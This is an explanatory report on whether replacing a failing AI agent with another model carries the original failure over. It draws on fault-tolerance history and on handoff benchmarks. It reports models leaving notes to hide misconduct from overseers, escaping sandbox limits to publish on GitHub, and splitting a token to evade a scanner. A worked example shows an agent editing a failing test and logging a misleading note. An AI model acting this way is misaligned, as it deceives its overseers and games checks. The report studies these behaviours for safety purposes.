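# Does handing context to a replacement AI model carry the original model's failure with it?

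## What passes from one AI model to its replacement?

When an AI model does a task badly or misbehaves while doing it, the people who run it can replace it with another model. They often give the replacement the first model's conversation, plan, notes, and half-finished files. This saves repeating the work, but it may also carry over whatever went wrong. In this report, the first model is the one taken off the task, and the successor is the one that takes over. The handoff is the moment the successor takes over, together with everything it receives.

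A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Apart from chance, its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and its context, which is all the text it receives before producing its next output. Doing a task does not change the weights, even when the model makes a mistake.

A model appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier exchange with each new request. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's page for developers who use its Claude models, gives the same rule for switching models: "keep sending the whole conversation".

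An agent is a language model working in a loop. Software gives the model a task and tools, such as a command line or web search. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes its next request. A step is one turn of the loop. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. By step 40, much of what the model reads results from its own earlier choices.

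Some of what an agent does outlasts its context. It may have edited files, sent an email, or saved notes in a memory store, which keeps them outside the context for software to retrieve in later sessions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep such material between tasks. Besides memories, they include lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, commitments and workspaces that several agents share. They point out that such an agent adapts over time with no change to its weights. An operator who replaces only the model therefore changes the weights and leaves everything else as the first model left it, until somebody removes it.

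### What the successor can receive, and who wrote it

| Item | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) | The operator |
| Conversation | The user and the first model, in turns |
| Visible reasoning | The first model |
| Tool results | Programs, websites and other outside sources, in answer to requests the first model chose to make |
| Summary of the work so far | The first model, the successor or a third model |
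| Plan | Usually the first model, sometimes the user |
| Memory notes | The first model, or any other agent with access to the same store |
| Edited files | The first model, on top of the user's originals |
| Open permissions and credentials | The user or operator, sometimes at the first model's request |

The record of which model wrote what is easily lost in the transfer. When a model from another company has taken a turn in a Claude conversation, Anthropic's rule is to put that turn into the history as ordinary text and tool calls. Claude's side of the conversation then includes text that Claude did not write, called a prefill.

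The original model's reasoning is the part of the context most likely to be lost. Anthropic's rules let a Claude model use the reasoning of some other Claude models but not all. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the service leaves it out. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of handoffs between highly capable models and a cheaper one, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol does not expose its full reasoning, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 do. A successor without the first model's reasoning has less to mislead it, but it also misses any passage in which the first model admitted what it was doing.

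Replacing a long context with a model's summary of it is called compaction, and studies differ in which model writes the summary. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which studied changes of model partway through coding tasks, had the first model write it in one condition and the successor write it in another. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write it from the task description and the observable history. It also tested passing on the complete history, the last part of it verbatim, and a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. *AgentBaton* compared placing the history in the successor's context with supplying it as a log file.

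Even short memory notes deserve suspicion. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left itself notes meant to hide mistakes or misconduct from the human overseeing it. One instruction was "Be transparent only if asked". OpenAI reported "many" such cases. Any successor with access to those notes would read them too.

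The table leaves out what the first model has already done in the world, because nobody hands that over, but another model can still come across it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model got round the restrictions on its computing environment and published the results as a proposed code change on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but other participants in the same programming contest had already seen it, and Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that a third company was testing on the contest, read it and built on it.

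### Why operators change models

Misconduct is the most alarming reason to replace a model and the hardest to document. The model that published its results on GitHub also circumvented a scanner in another task. When the scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, it split the token into two fragments and rejoined them at runtime so that the scanner would not recognise it. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it further, added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not describe a second model taking over the interrupted sessions. A pause by the monitor is a natural point for a handoff, but at present the user who examines the paused session can let the same model continue.

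Replacing a model for misconduct also requires someone to notice the misconduct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol showed its undesirable tendencies "fairly overtly". It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

Poor performance is a more ordinary reason to switch models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said that the service chooses a model for each message and sends conversations that need extra thought to its reasoning models. That switch is made because difficulty is expected, rather than after a failure. *The Handoff Tax* tested switching after a weaker model has begun a coding task, when a stronger one tries to rescue it.

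Safety systems make the best-documented swaps. Several Claude models run alongside classifiers, automated checks that can stop a request on subjects such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Anthropic sends a flagged biology request from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the mechanics for developers who turn the feature on:

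1. The classifier stops the first model, and the service runs the same request on the fallback model.
2. If the first model was already streaming an answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. It does not get the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. Without streaming, it does not get the partial answer either.
3. Later requests in that conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

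The first model may have done nothing wrong when classifiers trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. Material that the user never typed can therefore cause the switch.

Retiring a model moves the most established conversations to a new one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026 and let its existing conversations continue with GPT-5.5. Earlier in the year, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a purpose) moved automatically to the closest current model. OpenAI writes in *What to expect when models change* that background a user has shared about interests, preferences or goals can also carry over. Because a failure doesn't prompt this kind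 of swap, nobody has a particular reason to check the old conversation for errors before the new model relies on it.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, when it becomes active. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, so they never become failures.

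Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program until every test in a suite passes. One test contradicts the rest of the specification, so the agent cannot honestly make every test pass. It should stop and tell the developer. Instead, at step 12, it edits the test so that it passes, writes "test was faulty, fixed" in its notes and moves on. At step 40, the operator replaces it with another model.

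Two errors date from step 12, a weakened test in the files and a misleading note. The failure occurs when the developer receives a report that the suite passes. If the replacement model takes over before then, it inherits errors that have not yet harmed anyone, and it can still restore the test and report the conflict.

The cause has two parts. On the account of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault outside a system can produce an error only where a weakness inside already lets it in. Here the outside fault is the impossible requirement, and the weakness is the model's readiness to edit a test that it cannot pass. That readiness lay dormant for as long as the model met only tests it could satisfy. (Where one draws the edge of the system matters. For someone studying the model alone, the edit at step 12 is already a failure. For the developer, who deals with the whole coding service, it is an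 error inside the machinery.)

### Three routes to the same failure

If the successor also ends by reporting a passing test suite that does not check what the developer asked for, it could have reached that result in three ways.

An inherited error is wrong state that the first model created and the handoff passed on. Here, that includes the note, the edited test, and any code the first model wrote after step 12 that passes only because the test is weak. The successor reads the note, runs the suite without editing anything, sees it pass and reports success.

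A standing trigger is a cause of the first failure that is still present after the swap. The impossible requirement is one example, because a successor that distrusts the note and restores the test meets the same obstacle as the first model. A web page containing a prompt injection (hidden instructions that a model obeys as if they came from its user) is another, for as long as the agent can reach the page. In Anthropic's deployed safety swaps, a user who switches back to Opus 5 after a fallback may set off the same safeguards again if the original request is still in the conversation, and Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

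A shared disposition is a tendency that both models have from training, whatever the handoff contains. If the successor also tends to edit tests when it gets stuck, it might have done so even without its predecessor's context. Models from the same company may well share dispositions. Forlini reported that OpenAI found troubling notes-to-self in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and again in a version of the later Astra model. The Astra notes urged independence from humans rather than concealment, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

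The routes need different repairs. Deleting the note and restoring the test does not fix an impossible requirement, and correcting the requirement leaves a weakened test in the files. The successor's final report may look the same in every case. Even if the successor reads the note and then reports success, that does not prove the note caused it to do so.

What can isolate inherited error is a comparison with a fresh start, which gives the successor the original task and original files, with nothing from the first model. The standing trigger and the shared disposition are present in both arms. Only the first model's leavings differ, so

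effect of the handoff = failure rate after the handoff − failure rate after a fresh start.

Suppose 60 in 100 successors report the false pass after a full handoff, and 45 in 100 do so after a fresh start. The handoff then adds 15 percentage points. An observer who saw only the 60 would wrongly blame the context for the other 45 as well, which the task and the successor's own training were enough to produce. A handoff can also lower the rate, since seeing a record of failed attempts may make the successor more cautious. To separate the effect of the task from that of the training, an experimenter could make the requirement possible to meet and rerun the fresh starts, or try successors with different training.

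Experiments often remove less than a fresh start does. In *The Handoff Tax*, all four ways of continuing the work keep the first model's edited files, including the one that drops its trajectory completely. Only the separate restart controls discard both. Applied to the coding agent, the conditions leave the following in place:

| Successor starts with | The note | The edited test | The impossible requirement |
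|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory and edited files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary and edited files | If the summary repeats it | Yes | Yes |
| Edited files alone | Only if the agent saved it in those files | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh start | No | No | Yes |

A successor in the third row receives no misleading account, but it can still fail through inherited error because it finds a passing test suite and no sign that anything is wrong with it.

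The comparison needs many runs on each side. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. *AgentBaton* addresses part of the reconstruction problem by replaying the first model's recorded actions in an isolated container, which restores the files to their state 30% or 75% of the way through the original run. This method can't reverse the effects of actions that have already reached other people. For example, OpenAI could close its model's proposal on GitHub, but later entries in the contest kept citing it.

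## What happened when earlier computer systems handed work to a spare?

Long before language models, engineers were replacing failed components in the middle of a job, and they had to decide what the spare should start from. In the 1970s and 1980s they settled on two opposite answers. In a recovery block, the spare program starts from a copy of the state saved before the first program ran. In a process pair, the spare continues from state that the first program sent it while working.

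### Recovery blocks

In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, reprinted from a 1975 paper), Randell wanted systems to cope with design mistakes left in their software as well as with broken hardware. De Florio and Blondia, in *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2008), think he was probably the first researcher to see that protection against hardware faults was far from enough. An engineer can replace a worn-out part with an identical spare and expect it to work, but an identical copy of a badly designed program contains the same mistake.

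A recovery block therefore holds at least two different programs for the same job, a primary and an alternate. It works like this:

1. The system saves the current state. This saved state is a checkpoint.
2. It runs the primary.
3. It applies an acceptance test, which is a check that a result must pass before the system relies on it.
4. If the result passes, the system discards the checkpoint and moves on. If the result fails, the system restores the checkpoint, a step known as rollback.
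5. It runs the alternate from the restored state and applies the test again.
6. If no alternate produces a result that passes, the block reports a failure to the program that called it.

Suppose an accounting program has to sort 500 invoices by date. The primary is a fast sorting routine with a bug that loses one invoice. The acceptance test checks that the dates are in order and that the list still has 500 invoices, so the result fails. The system restores the original 500 and runs a slower, simpler routine, which sorts them all.

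The rollback in step 4 is essential. If the alternate had started from what the primary left behind, it would have sorted the remaining 499 invoices correctly but could not have recovered the lost one, because that invoice was no longer in its input. In this report's terms, the alternate gets a fresh start and cannot inherit an error from the primary, provided that the checkpoint was sound and covers everything the primary changed.

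A mechanism called a recovery cache can keep the old value of each variable that the primary changes, so programmers don't have to work out in advance what to save. It can't undo effects beyond those variables, such as a message that another program has already acted on. Undoing those may mean rolling back the other program as well.

The method also depends on the acceptance test catching the error. A test that checked only the order of the dates would have accepted the 499 invoices, and the alternate would not have run.

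### Process pairs

A recovery block throws away everything the primary did. Redoing that work may take too long for a bank or a telephone company, whose customers may already have received replies that depend on it. Tandem Computers, which sold fault-tolerant machines for handling transactions, instead ran important programs as process pairs, two copies of the same program on different processors. The primary did the work and sent updates to the backup. If the primary's processor halted, the other processors detected that its regular "I'm alive" messages had stopped, and the backup took over.

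*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) compares five designs, which differ mainly in what the backup holds when it takes over.

| Design | What the backup has at takeover | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | The results of running the same instructions at the same time | A programming bug stops both copies in the same way |
| State checkpointing | State changes and replies that the primary sent before each major event | Hard to program |
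| Automatic checkpointing | All the primary's messages, which the system replays to rebuild its state | Sends a lot of data |
| Delta checkpointing | A description of each update, rather than a copy of the primary's memory | Hard to program |
| Persistence | Only a record of which sessions are open | The backup does not know what the primary was doing |

Gray noticed that the form of the handover affects whether errors pass to the backup. An older design sent the backup the changed contents of the primary's memory. Delta checkpointing instead sends an instruction, such as one to add 50 dollars to an account, and Gray thought this made a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup.

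The design that Gray preferred for most programs hands the least to the backup. A persistent backup starts with no memory of what the primary was doing, which Gray called amnesia, and the primary may have left the database half-changed. Gray therefore combined persistence with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or none do. When a primary fails, the system undoes its unfinished transactions and starts them again from the original requests. For unfinished work, this is close to a recovery block. The system keeps finished transactions, including any that the primary completed wrongly.

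### Why the same program often worked the second time

Process pairs helped with software faults even though both copies contained the same bugs. Gray's explanation was that most bugs left in well-tested software are transient. They appear only under rare conditions, such as a shortage of memory or an unlucky ordering of two operations, and those conditions have usually gone by the time the backup tries the same work. Gray called these Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because they tend to disappear when somebody looks for them. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, comes back every time the program receives the same input in the same state.

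Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, one of Tandem's system programs, on several dozen machines. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one stopped the second process too.

That figure comes from one mature program that checked itself constantly and stopped as soon as something looked wrong. In *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, Lee and Iyer (1995) studied a broader sample, using 200 reports from 1991 of processors that had halted, apparently because of faults in Tandem's operating system. After they excluded hardware and operating problems, 174 software failures remained, five of which did not fit the comparison. In 138 of the other 169 (82%), only one processor halted and the rest of the system kept going.

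The 82% overstates how often a backup did the same work successfully. In 28 of the 138 cases, the backup never had to repeat the task that caused the failure, often because the task was an operator's command that the system did not resubmit. In another 22, the processor that halted was running a backup, so no work had to be taken over. Leaving out both groups gives 88 of 119, or 74%. Lee and Iyer could confirm only 40 cases in which the backup ran the failed task again and avoided the fault. The real number may be higher, because the causes of 26 single halts remained unknown.

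One case shows why some errors did not recur on the backup. The primary requested a buffer, a piece of memory for temporary data. None was free, but because of a bug the buffer manager reported success, and the primary halted when it tried to use a buffer that did not exist. The backup had the same bug, but it ran on a less busy processor, where a buffer was probably available, so the bug was not triggered.

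In another case, a program copied one byte too many and overwrote a tag at the end of a buffer. The data was intact, and the primary sent it to the backup. The system later found the damaged tag and halted the processor. The error in the primary's state did not reach the backup because the checkpoint did not include buffer tags.

When a second processor did halt, the cause was usually the same fault. Lee and Iyer found 24 cases in which the backup of the failed primary could not continue, and they knew the cause in 21. The original fault recurred in 17 of those, and a different fault occurred during the takeover in the other four. Their figures do not separate backups that received corrupted state from backups that ran the same code on the same request, the distinction most important to this report. They doubted that a third copy would help much, since a fault that stops two copies may well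 stop a third.

Handing work to a spare looks much less effective for ordinary applications. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined reports of 139 serious bugs in three open-source programs: the web server Apache, the desktop software GNOME and the database MySQL. For each bug, they asked whether a backup could survive it if the recovery system preserved all of the program's state and used no knowledge of how the program worked.

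| Program | Recurs on the same requests | Depends on a condition likely to persist | Likely to vanish on retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 38 | 4 | 2 |

Only 12 of the 139 faults, or 9%, would probably have gone away on their own. One release of Apache crashed whenever it received a very long web address, and a backup would have crashed on that address too. A full disk would probably still be full after the takeover. Some of the persistent conditions were inside the program's own state. If Apache had slowly used up some resource and failed to release it, a recovery system that restored everything would also restore the shortage. The backup would then inherit the failure because the handover had worked as intended.

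The gap between 82% and 9% is partly due to differences in method. The Michigan researchers judged from bug reports and did not run any backups. They counted each bug once, however often it occurred, and users may not report a crash that they cannot reproduce. They also assumed that the backup must perform every task the user requested, which the Tandem backups often did not have to do. But the two sets of results agree that a spare running the same program survives when something about its situation differs from the first program's. The more exactly a handover reproduces that situation, the fewer faults the spare survives.

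### Ariane 5

A spare can also fail without receiving any state from the unit it replaces. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software and ran in parallel, with one active and the other on standby.

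The software in each unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On this flight the number was too large, so the conversion caused an error and each unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the rocket's main computer had no working unit to switch to.

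The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had a much lower horizontal velocity early in flight. They had checked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed its value would stay well within limits and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Nobody tested the units against Ariane 5's expected trajectory. The calculation that caused the loss of the rocket was useful only before lift-off.

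Both units had the same weakness, and the rocket's trajectory would keep triggering it. A fresh start would not have helped, because the standby unit had in effect already had one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a habit of designing only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and relying on its twin is sensible when a component breaks at random, but when the cause is a design error, the same rule shuts down both units even though their hardware works. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its response to the inquiry, the European Space Agency promised to stop the calculation after lift-off and to remove the automatic shutdown.

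After it shut down, the active unit did pass data to a working unit, but to the main computer rather than the spare. The data was diagnostic, but the main computer treated it as real flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, which broke up the rocket. The main computer was working correctly but had no way to identify the data as a failure report.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

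An obvious remedy is to have different people write the spare. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares their outputs. With three versions, two correct programs should outvote one that makes a mistake. The main obstacle used to be cost, because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

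A spare version of a program helps only when it doesn't fail on the same inputs as the original. Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written versions fail on different inputs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

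This can happen without any contact between the programmers, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Let *d* be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. The average failure rate is the mean of *d* over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is the mean of *d*², and

mean of *d*² = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

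Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no version fails on them, while each version has an even chance of failing on the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 25 inputs in a million, but here they fail together on 2,500.

The example also applies to spares that operators call in only after a failure. The second version fails on one in 200 inputs overall, but on half of the inputs where the first version has already failed. It looks much worse after a handover because it receives the hard cases, not because the handover has harmed it.

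Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, nobody can establish by experiment that versions fail independently, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A second version can still be useful. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one hypothesis about the method, that failures are statistically independent. In the example above, the second version still works in half of the cases where the first fails, whereas an identical copy would work in none.

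Language models have more in common than the programmers in that experiment did, because developers train them on overlapping collections of public text and sometimes on the output of other models. This overlap is a good reason to expect correlated errors, but it doesn't show how large the correlation is for a given pair. An operator can estimate it by giving both models the same tasks from a fresh start, then comparing how often both fail with the product of their separate failure rates, which is the rate expected if their failures were independent. It also helps to record whether they fail in the same way, because a person or program comparing their answers could notice two different wrong answers, while two identical ones would seem to confirm each other.

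### What carries over to AI models

An operator who replaces an AI model because it failed gives the successor an unusually hard set of tasks. A fair comparison between a handoff and a fresh start has to test both on those same tasks, because comparing the handoff with the successor's average success rate elsewhere will make almost any handoff look harmful.

Gray's division of bugs fits language models less well. A model's output usually involves some chance, so the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same context. Its failures often occur in only some fraction of attempts, which puts them somewhere between a Bohrbug and a Heisenbug. When a successor does better than the first model, part of the improvement may come from having another try. Operators can check this by letting the original model try again too.

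The Tandem results also depended on programs that stopped soon after something went wrong. Lee and Iyer warn that detecting an error late makes recovery and diagnosis harder. The coding agent in the previous section built on its weakened test from step 12 to step 40 while every check it ran passed, so restoring its state from step 39 would also restore the error.

A Tandem backup and a replacement language model differ most in how they use what they receive. The Tandem backup read a checkpoint in a fixed format. A wrong account balance would have been harmful, but the backup would have used it only as a balance, not as guidance on how to treat other customers. A language model receives its predecessor's work mostly as text, and any sentence in that text can affect any later decision.

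The agent's note, "test was faulty, fixed", is a false statement about a file. It also gives a reason not to look at the test again and an example of what to do with the next test that won't pass. A plan with the line "adjust remaining tests as needed" would go further and act as an instruction. If someone deletes the false statement from the file, as an engineer would correct a bad value in a checkpoint, the reason and the example may remain elsewhere in the conversation.

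The same flexibility lets the successor check its predecessor's work, which no Tandem backup could do. If a balance was correctly formatted, the backup had no way to check whether the primary had made a mistake. A language model can read the note, open the test, compare it with the specification and conclude that its predecessor was wrong.

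## Does a stronger model recover from a weaker model's mistakes?

A stronger model usually recovers only partly from a weaker model's mistakes. In most of the coding experiments, a strong model that took over from a weak one solved more tasks than the weak model did alone, but fewer than it solved from a fresh start. The weak model's trajectory and its edited files can both hurt the strong model's performance, and how much each contributes varies between pairs of models.

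The experiments in this section measure mistakes, not misconduct. A run fails when the code does not pass its tests or the answer is wrong, and nobody checks whether the first model cheated or hid something. (The next section covers misconduct, which a good successor can also leave in place: Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found that leading models passed 97% of a set of tasks alone and 81% when they took over from a weaker model that had misbehaved.)

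### Changing models partway through a coding task

The largest experiment is *The Handoff Tax*, by four researchers at Amazon Web Services. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The agent receives the report and the code, and tests then check its repair. The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 (weak) and Opus 4.7 (strong), and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna (weak) and GPT-5.6 Sol (strong).

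The researchers fixed the switch points in advance rather than waiting for the weak model to get into trouble. For easy, medium and hard tasks separately, they chose seven points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps in the weak model's solo runs. On medium tasks, Haiku handed over between steps 35 and 66, and Luna between steps 8 and 11. If the weak model finished before the switch point, the run did not count.

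In all four types of handoff, the successor kept the edited files. It also received the full trajectory, a summary written by the first model, a summary it wrote itself, or nothing more. The researchers tested each type at all seven points and in both directions, weak to strong and strong to weak. Including each model working alone, that made 58 set-ups per pair and 58,000 runs in total.

They measured how much of the strong model's advantage survived the handoff:

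quality recovery = 100 × (pass rate after handoff − weak model's pass rate) ÷ (strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate).

A score of 0 means the successor did no better than the weak model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the strong model alone. All three pass rates come from the same tasks. The researchers calculated the score at each of the seven switch points and averaged the results, so it differs slightly from a score calculated from the average pass rates below.

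| Weak to strong | Claude: pass rate | Claude: recovery | GPT: pass rate | GPT: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | 0 | 58.7% | 0 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | 100 | 83.7% | 100 |
| Full trajectory and edited files | 69.2% | 47 | 67.5% | 36 |
| First model's summary and edited files | 71.8% | 60 | 68.8% | 40 |
| Successor's summary and edited files | 69.6% | 49 | 68.8% | 40 |
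| Edited files alone | 72.4% | 64 | 79.7% | 84 |

When the strong model received the full trajectory, it recovered less than half of its advantage in both pairs. It did better when it received only the files, by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). These intervals account for variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the same task, because the researchers ran each set-up once per task.

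In the GPT pair, Sol did almost as badly with a summary of Luna's work as with the full trajectory, and about 11 points worse than with the files alone. Since a summary is far shorter than a trajectory, the length of the context is unlikely to be the main problem for this pair. Something in the content of Luna's account seems to hurt Sol's performance, even when the account is summarised.

These pass rates average over good and bad work by the first model. The weak models would have solved about 60% of the tasks on their own, so many of the trajectories they handed over were on course to succeed.

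### Harm from the trajectory and harm from the files

*The Handoff Tax* constructs its fresh-start controls from existing runs, using the strong model's solo result on each task and adding the cost of the weak model's abandoned work. Using solo results is reasonable because a fresh start hands over nothing from the weak model. The resulting fresh-start pass rates are 79.2% and 83.7%.

The researchers do not divide the loss between the trajectory and the files, but their averages allow a rough split.

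| | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall (fresh start minus full handoff) | 79.2 − 69.2 = 10.0 points | 83.7 − 67.5 = 16.2 points |
| Disappears when the trajectory is dropped | 72.4 − 69.2 = 3.2 points | 79.7 − 67.5 = 12.2 points |
| Remains with the edited files | 79.2 − 72.4 = 6.8 points | 83.7 − 79.7 = 4.0 points |

(The 3.2 differs from the published 3.1 because of rounding.) Clearing the conversation but keeping the files would remove three quarters of the shortfall for the GPT pair, but only about a third for the Claude pair.

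The timing of the switch may explain part of the difference. Haiku had usually worked for dozens of steps before the handoff and Luna for about ten, so Haiku had more chances to leave bad edits behind. Both kinds of harm are larger for late switches (25th to 50th percentile) than for early ones (5th to 15th) when measured with the same subtraction.

| | Trajectory | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, early switch | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
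| Claude, late switch | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |
| GPT, early switch | 8.9 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT, late switch | 14.7 points | 5.2 points |

Late switches cover a somewhat different set of tasks because they include only those the weak model was still working on. But the strong models' solo pass rates were similar for both sets, so harder tasks probably do not explain the whole increase.

The split between harm from the trajectory and harm from the files depends on the order of removal. The experiment removes the trajectory first and then the files, with no condition that keeps the trajectory but restores the original files. Some harm may require both. In the earlier coding agent example, the note "test was faulty, fixed" may stop the successor from looking at the weakened test. If the successor finds the bad edit once the note is removed, the calculation attributes the entire failure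 to the trajectory, even though the edit was also necessary. The researchers also published no confidence intervals for the comparison between files alone and a fresh start, so the 6.8 and 4.0 are less certain than the gains from dropping the trajectory.

The successor that received only files was also told in a short message that a previous agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in place. The successor with the full trajectory received no such notice, and the earlier turns appeared in its context as its own.

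In a separate test with the Claude pair, the researchers kept the full trajectory and added a notice that the preceding work came from an agent using a different model. Opus's pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%. On the same tasks, Opus solved 72.1% with the files alone and 78.8% from a fresh start. The notice closed about an eighth of the gap between the full trajectory and a fresh start, and the researchers gave no confidence interval for this small gain. The notice did not warn that the earlier work might be wrong or ask Opus to check it, so a stronger message might do more. The researchers did not repeat the test with the GPT pair, where the trajectory did much more harm.

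### Putting the history in a file

*AgentBaton* tested a more thorough way of separating the successor from its predecessor's turns. In this setup, the successor began a new session with the original task and a log file it could search or read as it wished, instead of receiving the history in its context. The edited files were the same either way.

The weak model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a local workstation. Alone, it solved 29.2% of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The table gives the DeepSWE pass rates of three strong models that took over after 30% or 75% of the weak model's run.

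| Successor | Alone | 30%, in context | 30%, log file | 75%, in context | 75%, log file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 61.1% | 51.3% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 47.8% | 62.0% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 73.5% | 70.8% | 58.4% | 67.3% |

The log file gave the better result in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 14 points. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, it matched or beat the in-context history all six times. The successor had access to the same record either way, so the form in which a history arrives affects how much harm it does. The experiment cannot tell whether the log helped because the successor read less of it or because the history no longer looked like its own work. (A later section examines why models tend to continue what they find in their context.)

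Small differences in this table may be noise. A single task is worth almost a percentage point, and *AgentBaton* gives two solo figures for GLM 5.3 at the same effort setting, 61.1% and 69.0%. But Kimi K3's fall from 73.5% alone to 37.2% after a late handoff in context is far too large to dismiss as noise. The lower score is closer to the weak model's solo result than to Kimi K3's own.

### Work that looks finished

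*The Handoff Tax* interrupted the weak model while it was working. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the first model had wrongly declared the job done. They had three relatively cheap models attempt tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and kept 198 cases in which the model submitted its work as complete but failed the hidden tests. Five other models then received the original request and the files or machine as the first model had left them, with no history and no hint that anything was wrong. The same five also tried the tasks from a clean start.

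The inherited work lowered success by 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, depending on the successor. The successors did not receive the first model's trajectory, so all of this harm came from the state that the first model left behind.

The inherited code was often nearly right. The median DeepSWE case already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Successors tended to look over the existing changes, keep them and miss the part of the request that the first model had left out, which Li and colleagues call acceptance bias. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same successor passed most of those tests from a clean start. In one case, a successor inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted without changing any files. From a clean start, it passed all 11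 of the tests that the inherited code failed.

These losses are much larger than the 6.8- and 4.0-point losses that remained with the files in *The Handoff Tax*, but the figures are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues selected only failed work and did not tell the successor that anyone had worked on the task, whereas the weak models in *The Handoff Tax* would often have succeeded. An operator who replaces a model because its finished work was wrong is closer to the situation in *SWE-Residual*, unless the operator tells the successor what failed.

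### When the stronger model goes first

*The Handoff Tax* found that a weak successor, unlike a strong one, does better with another model's trajectory than without it, so a trajectory is not harmful simply because another model wrote it.

| Strong to weak | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Strong model's files alone | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Strong model's files and full trajectory | 65.6% | 81.0% |
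| Strong model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

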